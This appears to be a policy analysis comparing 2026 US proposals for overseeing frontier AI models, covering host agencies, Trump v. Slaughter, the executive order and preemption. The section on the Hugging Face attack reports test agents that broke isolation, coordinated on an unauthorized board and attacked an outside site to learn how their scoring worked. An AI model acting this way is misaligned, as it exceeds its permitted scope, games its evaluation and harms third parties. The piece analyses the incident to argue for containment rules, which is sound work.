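In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a different role for Commerce. According to press reports, their plan would place a duty of care on developers, which the Secretary of Commerce would enforce, and give federal courts a role in blocking a dangerous model. The three were still negotiating, so the reported terms were not bill text and could change.

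A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The FRONTIER Act mostly regulates frameworks, reports and audits, whereas a duty of care would apply to what a developer did, so a company with excellent paperwork could still violate that duty. But "reasonable" has no settled meaning for a technology this new, and developers might not learn what the law required until the Secretary or a judge ruled against one of them. Auditors' reports could help by showing what careful companies do.

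The FRONTIER Act may differ most from the House bill in the role it gives the courts. It would let the Secretary block a model first and defend the decision later. Requiring the Secretary to persuade a judge first would give developers more protection against a mistaken or political order, but it would slow the government's response in an emergency.

Not every proposal of 2026 relied on Commerce. Marsha Blackburn's March draft kept the Department of Energy program from S. 2938.

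Representatives Don Beyer (D-Virginia), Sara Jacobs (D-California) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) worked on an outline for a SAFE AI Act. On 16 September, Beyer also joined Rep. Lori Trahan in pressing House leaders to act immediately on AI (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The next day, Saxena reported, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December on a package that could include it.

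## Which arguments for each choice of agency hold up?

Two of the five main proposals would put oversight in the Commerce Department. S. 5616 would have let officials forbid a model's release after an unfavorable review, while the FRONTIER Act would let them stop a model only in an emergency. The table compares all five proposals, using the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July 2026, before Trahan announced her revisions.

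| | Host | Models covered | Trigger | Power over release | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 framework | New independent body | General-purpose models such as GPT-4, and high-risk uses | Developing such a model | License, on unstated grounds | None stated |
| 2024 framework | Four options | Over 10^26 operations, and general-purpose or intended for certain dangerous fields | Start of training, then release | License for each model, in tiers | None stated |
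| S. 5616 | New office in Commerce | Much the same, if accessible to U.S. users | Plan to release | Veto after a review | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for releasing a forbidden model |
| S. 2938 | Department of Energy | Any over 10^26 operations | Developing such a model | Only against developers who don't take part | At least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | New under secretary in Commerce | Foundation models over 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for richer developers | Training, release, internal use and incidents | Temporary emergency orders | Up to $1 million a day per violation; up to $10 million a day, and prison, for defying an emergency order |

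Suppose a company called Alder trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations and wants to sell access to it. Over the past three years it has earned $8 billion and spent $12 billion on AI.

- Under the 2023 framework, Alder would register and apply for a license, which the oversight body could refuse.
- Under the 2024 framework, it would notify the oversight body before training and apply for a license before release. The body could refuse, or allow access only for vetted customers.
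- Under S. 5616, it would run the government's test on the model and send in the results. The under secretary could forbid the release, and Alder could appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.
- Under S. 2938, it would join the Energy Department's program and hand over whatever the Secretary requested. After that, nobody could stop the release because of what the tests found.
- Under the FRONTIER Act, it would publish a safety framework and a report on the model, and hire auditors. If it followed these rules, only an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce could stop the model.

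If Alder had used 9 × 10^25 operations, only the 2023 framework could have covered its model, however dangerous it was. If S. 5616 had put the same office in the Department of Energy, the veto would have worked the same way. An argument for a particular host agency therefore has to be about something other than strictness, such as what its staff know or how well they can resist pressure.

### Expertise and secrecy

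CAISI has more experience testing general-purpose models than most of the government, but it has very little money. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for 2026, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which CAISI got $10 million, according to a letter to House appropriators published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants the center to grow, puts CAISI's current funding at about $15 million a year because it also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. It estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead, so $15 million would pay for about 43 of them, with nothing left for computing power.

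The President has requested $27 million for the center for 2027. That is close to the $26 million the institute thinks necessary for a "limited" CAISI, which could run basic tests on new American and foreign models. The institute estimates that the center would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. Building and running evaluations would take $38.3 million of that, not counting computing and support staff. These are an advocate's estimates, based on interviews with testing organizations and staffing levels at similar institutes. But the administration apparently also considers the center too small, since its request would nearly double the center's budget.

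CAISI published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, praised this work in a letter, saying that CAISI had found significant security vulnerabilities in the models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI did not need the company's help. The evaluations are good evidence that CAISI's staff can test a model they have, but weaker evidence that they could get what they needed from an American developer that didn't want to cooperate.

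Testing a model takes skills that a weapons scientist may not have. A model's performance depends partly on the software around it, so testers have to try several setups to find out what it can do. The Institute for Progress notes that testers also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning. A wrong answer might mean the model lacks the ability or the question was flawed. CAISI's staff do this work, but some experienced people have left. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* mentions the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, and describes CAISI as sidelined and short of talent.

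The Energy Department's advantage is that its scientists can judge whether an answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration since 2024 to test whether its models could help someone build a nuclear weapon, and in 2025 it announced a filter, developed with the agency, that flags conversations on the subject. A company can't check its model's answers against nuclear secrets it isn't allowed to see, so the government needs the department for this work. But Anthropic took part voluntarily, and the tests covered only one of the risks in these bills. Most scientists in the department's laboratories work on other things, and S. 2938 provides no money to move any of them to AI testing.

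Energy may also find it easier to hire. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of federal pay scales at around $250,000 and calls that a fraction of what even median AI talent earns in industry. Those scales don't apply to scientists at most of the national laboratories, because they work for contractors and are not civil servants. S. 5616 would have exempted up to 50 of its office's staff from the scales. Paying 50 people $350,000 each would have cost $17.5 million a year, so the bill's $50 million would have lasted less than three years even if the office had spent it on nothing else.

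The case for Energy also depends on its handling of secrets, but other agencies hold most of the government's secrets about cyberattacks. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of classified tests of models' cyber abilities. According to Budd's letter, the NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Neither Commerce nor Energy leads this work, although cyberattacks have become the most pressing risk in these bills.

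An agency's expertise is also of little use if it can't access the models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is responsible for defending the country's power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. The Institute for Progress reports that the agency still couldn't use Claude Mythos, a model able to carry out large cyberattacks, weeks after Anthropic released it. S. 2938 would give the Department of Energy access by making developers hand over their models, but it wouldn't do the same for the agencies that know most about hacking. S. 5616 would have brought in staff from eight agencies, including the NSA, but would have given its office less authority to obtain the models.

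Expertise is a strong argument for giving the Department of Energy a part in testing AI models for nuclear risks. It is a weaker argument for putting the department in charge of all frontier AI oversight, because no single department has experts on all the risks. Whichever agency Congress chose would need the legal right to examine models and a reliable way to borrow experts.

### Independence after Trump v. Slaughter

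A regulator can be independent of the President, of the companies it regulates, or of both. The "independent oversight body" in the 2023 framework might have been independent of both. Independence from the President matters if he wants a quick license for a company he favors, or a long delay for one that has criticized him. It also keeps a new administration from immediately reversing what the last one did.

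Congress traditionally provided this protection by creating a commission whose members the President couldn't easily fire. The Federal Trade Commission has five members with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three can come from one party. By law, the President could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that rule in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In March 2025, President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners without citing any of those causes. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

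On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against Rebecca Slaughter, a Federal Trade Commission member whom President Trump had fired. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the President, who must be able to remove the officials who use it on his behalf. The Court held that the commission uses executive power when it writes rules with the force of law, investigates businesses and takes them to court. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, so the President can now fire the commission's members whenever he likes.

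A commission that licensed frontier models would do much the same kind of work as the trade commissioners, so its members would have no more job security. Congress could still give them seven-year terms, but the President could end any term early. A limit on members from one party wouldn't help much either, because a commission with three Republicans and two empty seats would comply with it.

Slaughter argued that Congress could reasonably limit the grounds for firing certain officials. The majority replied that this would let Congress take over the Department of Commerce and many other agencies in the same way. Under that reasoning, a bill also could not protect an AI under secretary in Commerce from being fired.

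The Court left open whether the Federal Reserve is different, and it accepted that Congress can create some offices with no executive power. In a separate case, it ruled that the administration had failed to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, argue her case when the President fired her for cause, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. An AI regulator could hardly claim the Federal Reserve's possible exception, which rests on a tradition going back to the country's first national banks. A body that only studied models and reported to Congress would have a better chance of keeping its independence, but it couldn't issue licenses or stop a release.

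The ruling surprised few lawyers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that over the previous year or so, the Court had let Trump dismiss members of several other commissions while their cases continued. Hawley and Blumenthal may have considered this when they dropped their proposed independent body in September 2025, though neither has said so.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, observed that the agencies keep their powers and that those powers now belong to the President. The law firm Gibson Dunn's client note *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that he urged the Court to enforce other limits on agencies, including the rule that Congress may not delegate its lawmaking power. A law that let an agency refuse licenses without stating the grounds, as the 2023 framework might have, would invite that kind of challenge whichever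 department housed the agency.

CAISI's recent history shows why people wanted independence. Budd wrote his letter in June 2026 because of reports that the center had orders to stop publishing its test results on frontier models. He asked the administration to let it keep publishing as far as possible. He could only ask, because no statute requires CAISI to publish anything. A legal duty to publish would now protect the center's work better than job security for its director, because the Court has made that security very hard to provide. An official who suppressed a report would then be breaking the law, and Congress would know that a report was missing.

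The FRONTIER Act would also limit a President's control by spreading enforcement beyond the executive branch. State attorneys general, whom the President can't fire, could sign up to sue developers for breaking the rules on reports and audits. But if the U.S. Attorney General sued first, the states couldn't sue the same company over the same violations until that case ended. A U.S. Attorney General who wanted to protect a company could file a weak case and keep the states out for years.

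In another respect, the FRONTIER Act offers less protection than S. 5616. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the new under secretary, whereas the President appoints all the department's other under secretaries with the Senate's approval. Under S. 5616, senators could have questioned a nominee about ties to AI companies and rejected one they didn't trust.

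After *Slaughter*, Congress can still protect regulators from the companies' influence by barring them from owning shares in AI developers or working for one soon after leaving the government. Hawley worried in 2023 that the industry would capture its regulator, and rules like these would address that worry equally well in a commission or a department.

A related worry is that Commerce might regulate American industry too lightly because it also promotes it. A NIST (2026) presentation lists the spread and adoption of AI throughout the economy first among CAISI's focus areas for 2026. Congress acted on a similar concern in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission and gave the regulation of nuclear power to a separate commission. But choosing Energy over Commerce wouldn't remove the conflict, because Energy's laboratories develop AI themselves. Commerce also already restrains the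 companies it promotes, since BIS blocks exports they want to make. An office with its own legal duties can work in such a department if the law limits what the department's leaders can tell it to do. The FRONTIER Act does little to limit them, because the Secretary could issue or withdraw an emergency order even if the under secretary disagreed.

### Speed and cost

An existing department can start work sooner than a new agency because it already has lawyers, offices and a payroll. Commerce's AI Safety Institute completed its first test of an unreleased model within about a year of its founding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a new agency, took up its main powers a year after Congress created it in July 2010. The Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013, because Republican senators objected to the bureau's design. A new AI agency could face a similar fight over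 its first leader, and so could a new office in an existing department if its head needed Senate confirmation.

The comparison makes Commerce look somewhat better than it should, because the institute did not have to write binding rules. Even with experienced staff, BIS took more than ten months just to propose its reporting rule, so the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline for regulations looks optimistic. Extending CAISI's authority would be faster than starting a second office alongside it.

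A department can also move money around while it waits for Congress. The Institute for Progress describes a NIST research account of about $1.1 billion, roughly 70 percent of which is flexible, and a Commerce fund that usually has tens of millions a year for one-time expenses. Other agencies could lend staff or pay CAISI to run evaluations for them. A new agency would have none of this until it got its first budget. But the advantage may be shrinking, since a June budget presentation by NIST (2026) lists only $729.2 million for the research account in 2027.

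A new agency would cost more, but probably not enough to decide the question. The institute's estimate of $350,000 per employee includes about $195,000 in salary, and the rest covers benefits, buildings, equipment and other overhead. Suppose a new agency had 150 staff and paid twice as much overhead for each of them as NIST does. The extra cost would be:

150 × ($350,000 − $195,000) ≈ $23 million a year.

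That is more than CAISI's whole budget but small compared with the billions a single frontier developer spends. Most of the cost of good oversight is hiring people who can test models, and they would be expensive at any agency.

Speed is therefore a good reason to start the regulator in an existing department, especially while models are improving quickly. It is a weaker reason to keep it there, because a delay of two or three years matters less for a law meant to last for decades. The Future of Life Institute suggests starting the regulator inside Commerce or Energy and separating it later, which would avoid much of the delay. After *Slaughter*, though, separating it would no longer free it from the President's control.

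### Would a release check have caught the Hugging Face attack?

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test of their hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

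METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, investigated the incident and reported that the test involved about 1,200 agents. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

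A government check at release would almost certainly not have stopped this. OpenAI was running the agents in an internal test, which neither S. 5616 nor S. 2938 would count as deployment. The check would still have been months away if the model was not yet on the market. If it was, the check would already have been over, and OpenAI could have used the model in internal tests whatever the result.

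An earlier check, such as the cyber evaluation in S. 5616 or the Energy Department's red teams in S. 2938, might still have shown that a single agent could break into a website. But the testers would probably not have seen hundreds of agents coordinating an attack unless they had run hundreds together.

Release checks could make such accidents more frequent. S. 5616 would have required every frontier developer to run a cyber evaluation, and the Hugging Face attack began during such an evaluation. The office might have reduced this risk without using its veto. If its red-teaming standards applied to unreleased models, it could have used them to make developers keep agents off the open internet during hacking tests. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department would also develop methods for containing dangerous models, but it could only recommend them.

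The FRONTIER Act comes closest to covering the incident because it applies to the internal use of models. For a company of OpenAI's size, the licensed auditor would also have to assess the risks from that use. If the 72-hour reporting deadline had started on 20 July, OpenAI's report would have been due by 23 July, 12 days after the attack began. The government could then have ordered an extra audit. These measures might have prevented a second attack, but not the first.

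OpenAI might also have disputed that it had anything to report. The bill lists "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident but doesn't define the term. A company could argue that agents in a hacking test were following its instructions, only against the wrong target. Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, evidently disagrees, since he called the incident a "loss of control at OpenAI", according to FedScoop. He also said that the incident showed the urgency of CAISI's mission. CAISI's expertise would have been useful in the investigation, but it has no power to inspect a developer's internal tests, and Obernolte's bill would not give it that power.

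The most direct protection would have been a rule on how companies run dangerous tests. It could have required companies to cut the agents off from outside networks, monitor what the agents sent one another, and have someone ready to stop the test. Inspectors from Commerce, Energy or a new agency could have enforced such a rule, but all of them would have missed the attack if their authority had covered only releases.

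### Choosing the powers and the host separately

For the most part, Congress can decide what the government may do about frontier models without first deciding which agency should do it, but there are two limits. Since *Slaughter*, Congress can't give a body the power to license models and also protect its leaders from removal by the President. Tests for nuclear risks also need the Energy Department's classified information and people cleared to use it, even if another department is in charge.

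Congress could still divide the work under that second limit. The Energy Department's laboratories could run the classified nuclear tests, the NSA could help with the cyber tests, and a Commerce Department official could decide whether to forbid a release. The law would have to require the testers to share enough of their results for that official to decide, and for the developer to understand and challenge the decision.

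## Why has none of these proposals become law?

As of early December 2026, Congress has not enacted a law putting an agency in charge of frontier models. S. 5616 expired with the last Congress. S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act are still in committee, and Lori Trahan was still reworking the latter on 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues. Lighter bills have advanced further but have not become law. The House Science Committee approved 11 AI bills in July, Saxena reported, and by mid-September none had reached the House floor.

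No committee or chamber has voted down any of the five main proposals. The reasons they stalled are harder to establish without votes showing who opposed them, because the only evidence is statements from the people who could have taken them up. The dispute over state laws is the best-documented obstacle, since both sides have explained their positions publicly. The influence of committee chairs and AI companies has to be partly inferred.

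### Committees with bills of their own

The Senate sent both S. 5616 and S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee, whose leading members had other plans for AI. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the committee when S. 5616 arrived, had spent much of that year on her own bill for voluntary testing. But S. 5616 had only 15 days left before that Congress ended, so even an enthusiastic chair could hardly have gotten it passed.

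S. 2938 is a better test, because the committee has had it for 14 months. Ted Cruz, who became chair in January 2025, has focused on other measures, beginning with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. By September 2026 he was backing a bill that Amy Klobuchar was writing on catastrophic risks, such as AI-enabled nuclear or biological threats. Klobuchar said the bill would require developers to work with government experts to test their models, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

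That is close to what S. 2938 would require, so opposition to mandatory testing may not be why Cruz hasn't advanced the bill. As a chair negotiating another bill, he has a reason not to advance a rival, but he does not appear to have explained his decision.

In the House, the choice of agency can also affect which committee gets a bill. On 23 July, the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. Their bill would give the power to shut down an AI system to the Department of Homeland Security instead of Commerce, and the House sent it to the Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes its terms:

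- It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if the company offering them to others had earned at least $500 million from them the previous year.
- Companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would have 15 days to report an incident.
- After consulting Commerce and intelligence officials, the department could order a slowdown or a shutdown.
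- Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

Incidents during red-teaming or other structured tests would not count. The bill would therefore probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began in such a test and which OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier.

Two House committees now have bills that would create an emergency shutdown power, each placing it in a different department, and Congress would have to reconcile them before either became law. The department a bill names doesn't always determine which committee receives it, however. S. 2938 would put the Department of Energy in charge, but the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee.

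### What AI companies asked for

Sam Altman has changed his position on government approval at least twice. In May 2023, he asked senators for an agency that could license the most capable models. In May 2025, he told Cruz at a Commerce Committee hearing that a system of prior government approval would be disastrous. On 3 June 2026, the day after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Altman was at the Capitol promoting an OpenAI plan that included mandatory review of models, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. In September, OpenAI publicly called for mandatory national safety rules.

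These positions conflict less than they seem to. In 2023, Altman wanted licenses only for later, more powerful systems, and a mandatory review need not include a power to forbid release. But the alternative to a federal law had also changed. No state regulated frontier developers in 2023, but by June 2026 California, New York and Illinois had laws on frontier safety. OpenAI was urging Congress to build on such laws, an approach it called "reverse federalism". A person familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor that states were "getting out ahead of the federal preemption" and that companies were growing impatient. The companies may have preferred a single set of federal rules, even strict ones, to many sets of state rules.

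Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law as a state assembly member, doubted OpenAI's sincerity. After the company's September statements, he wrote that he had never expected to see it claim "to have supported all the bills they lobbied against". Bores also had a personal grievance, because a political action committee called Leading the Future had spent more than $8 million that summer to defeat him in a Democratic primary for Congress. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of its largest donors, along with the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*. Brockman's donation is not a statement of OpenAI's policy, but other candidates would have noticed what happened to a legislator who had written a state AI law.

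The clearest case of companies resisting a license in 2026 involved an idea from the White House rather than Congress. That spring Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested approving AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The tech industry and other White House officials resisted the idea, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. There is no comparable evidence that lobbying stopped S. 5616 or S. 2938, although companies have little reason to openly fight a bill that stalls in committee.

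Industry support can also turn some lawmakers against a bill. Semafor reported that Republicans who distrust technology companies, such as Josh Hawley, were reluctant to give AI firms anything that looked like a win. OpenAI's acceptance of a compromise might therefore have lost it the support of Hawley, the senator who most wanted federal testing.

### What the White House wanted

On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked the only federal reporting requirement for frontier developers. Any oversight bill after that needed his signature or enough votes to override his veto. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a list of requests for an AI law, asking lawmakers to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026).

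That request would rule out the independent body proposed in the 2023 framework. It might also rule out the FRONTIER Act's new under secretary, who would write regulations, though the administration could have treated an official inside Commerce as part of an existing body.

Inaction became harder to defend in April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Officials then drafted an executive order on reviewing such models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that an early draft would have made the review mandatory, while CSIS described the version just before the final one as voluntary. They may have been describing different drafts.

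The order that Trump signed on 2 June, which the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives in full, relies on a classified test of hacking ability. The Secretary of the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop the test and agree on a voluntary process with developers. The process has three steps:

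1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose which partners get it early.

The order gives the agencies in the congressional proposals only a small part. It provides for consultation with the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, and does not mention the Department of Energy. It also replaces the threshold of 10^26 operations with measured ability, which Altman had told senators in 2023 was more accurate. But it measures only hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens and poor at hacking would not qualify.

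The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that Section 3(c) of the order, which disclaims mandatory licensing, ruled out an FDA for AI. But it argues that the order also created something a mandatory system would need, a government test of whether a model has become dangerous. Congress could later attach a legal duty to that test.

The order also affected the talks in Congress. The day after it came out, Cantwell told Semafor that before the order, "we were willing to talk". She also seemed to doubt that a bill could pass that year, pointing out that it was June.

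### Is the unpublished framework a license?

The administration finished its framework for testing AI models in August, and an official stressed that it was voluntary, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But CBS News reported on 10 September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the White House had still not released the text.

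*Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (The Blaze, 2026) repeats details leaked to Axios about a government review of AI models. The review covers closed models with abilities that could threaten national security and exempts open models. The government examines each model in a secure environment for 30 days, during which the company must limit its own employees' use of it. If the leaks are accurate, the exemption reverses the approach of the 2024 framework, under which permission to release a model openly would have been the hardest to get.

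Critics argue that the administration now runs a licensing system without a statute. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes this case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), citing what happened to two companies. On 12 June, ten days after the order, Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch but had limited it "at the request of the US government". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

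The think tank concedes that no single step amounts to a license. It argues that after the action against Anthropic, no developer could safely treat a government request as optional. It also points out that the President could use secret rules to favor or punish a company. It adds that without public rules, the administration could secretly name one political party a trusted partner and exclude the other.

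*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, reaches a similar conclusion. It calls the program a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and objects that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. With an ordinary license, a developer could at least read the criteria, although the 2023 framework would not have provided any either.

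Others read the order as light regulation or none. CSIS called it an acknowledgment that the administration had to do something, "no matter how timid". A commentary in Just Security noted that the President could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute, and predicted that courts would quickly block any attempt. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute took a middle position in *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*. One of its experts praised the order for stopping short of licensing, while another warned against turning voluntary cooperation into "an unofficial system of AI governance".

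These three were reacting to the text of the order. The critics have better evidence about what followed, because Commerce removed Anthropic's models from the market and OpenAI waited for approval. But Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic within weeks, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. It is unclear what would happen to a developer that released a covered model without offering it for review. If Commerce left the company alone, the program would be voluntary in practice as well as on paper.

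Just Security's legal point doesn't settle the matter either, because Commerce relied on export controls, which do have a basis in statute. A court might have had to decide whether that statute lets the government withdraw a model from the American public, but the controls ended first.

By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not tell which models the framework covered or who had access to it. In his Center for American Progress article, he asked Congress to give the President a clear but temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a vote by Congress. The informal system can therefore be used to argue for a law. No official has said so, but the system may also have made a law less urgent for the administration, which has shown that it can delay a release without one.

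Trump's statements have been inconsistent. He earlier said he favored kill switches and other safety measures. On 14 September, according to Solender, he dismissed warnings of an AI takeover as a "HOAX" in a post and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also promised that AI and data centers would be a greater economic engine than oil or the Internet. On 13 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation".

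### The price of federal rules

Since 2025, the debate over federal oversight has been tied to preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws. The basic bargain is that companies accept federal duties and in return no longer have to follow different rules in different states. It works only if supporters of state laws think the federal duties are worth the loss of those laws.

Republican leaders first tried to get preemption without offering much federal regulation in exchange. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove Cruz's ten-year moratorium from a budget bill, on an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. In September, Cruz said the idea was "not at all dead" (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). An attempt to add preemption to the annual defense bill also failed. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal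 Preemption* reported that in March 2026 House Republican leaders and the White House hoped to attach it to a package of bills on children's online safety.

In the meantime, Trump tried to restrain the states by executive order, though an order cannot repeal a state law. His order of 11 December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It also directed White House advisers to work with Congress on a law that would preempt state rules, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), which notes that opposition from members of Congress, including Republicans, had delayed the order.

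The administration also intervened in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, had proposed requiring developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to write safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable bill". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration was thus discouraging state oversight before any federal oversight existed to replace it.

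Obernolte and Trahan's June draft was a more serious offer because it paired a three-year freeze on state laws about model development with audits and incident reports. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that Trahan's office acknowledged the draft would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on labeling AI content. California, New York and Illinois would have lost control of their frontier safety laws to the federal government.

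The offer failed to win over many of the people whose support the sponsors needed. Labor unions and consumer groups opposed it. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the freeze in court. They feared that companies would use the freeze on development rules to challenge state rules on use as well.

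Lieu has said that federal rules could preempt state ones once Congress sets a "reasonable standard", but he rejects a law that treats the federal standard as a ceiling. If Congress gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and a state gave them 24, a federal ceiling would let every company take 72 hours, while under a federal floor, companies operating in that state would have to report within 24. Trahan's November revisions to the FRONTIER Act would make the federal rules a floor.

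That gives companies much less of what they wanted. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had argued for a single national standard partly on financial grounds. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, almost all of it from taxes on growth he expected from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

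Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes by 1 December, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without him. The preemption dispute has therefore divided the two main sponsors of an oversight bill. The dispute cannot explain the earlier failures, because it began in Congress only in 2025. By then, S. 5616 had expired, and Blumenthal and Hawley had let two years pass without turning their 2023 framework into a licensing bill.

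### The November elections

Democrats won control of both chambers on 3 November 2026, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. This gives Congress a mandate to act, but voters worried about electricity bills may want quite different laws from voters worried about rogue models.

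The new majorities can investigate without the President's consent. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects them to ask how changes in leadership and staffing have affected the independence of CAISI, which by November had been renamed again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Legislation is harder because the President can veto it. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

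Democrats also disagree about who in Congress should write an AI law. Lieu privately urged his party's leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI, which would combine work now spread over many committees. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule one out. But in November, some of the Democrats in line to lead committees were trying to stop it because they feared losing authority, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. A select committee would speed up legislation only if the House let it write bills, the power those leaders would least like to share. The House will settle the question in the rules it adopts in January, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026).

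In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland had backed a joint committee of both chambers. On 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) reports that Cantwell will probably chair the Commerce Committee again. The next bill like S. 5616 or S. 2938 may therefore need the approval of a senator whose own bill relies on voluntary testing. In September, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, revived the idea of a new agency by calling for a federal AI regulator like those for nuclear energy and aircraft.

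Some sponsors hope to pass their bills before the new Congress begins. Lieu said on 9 November that his shutdown bill "can be done in a lame duck session", the weeks between the election and January. Obernolte still hoped in late November that the House would pass his summer legislation, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti. But the AI measures with the best chance of being added to the year-end defense bill concern chip exports, and Johnson and Jeffries have both supported adding them.

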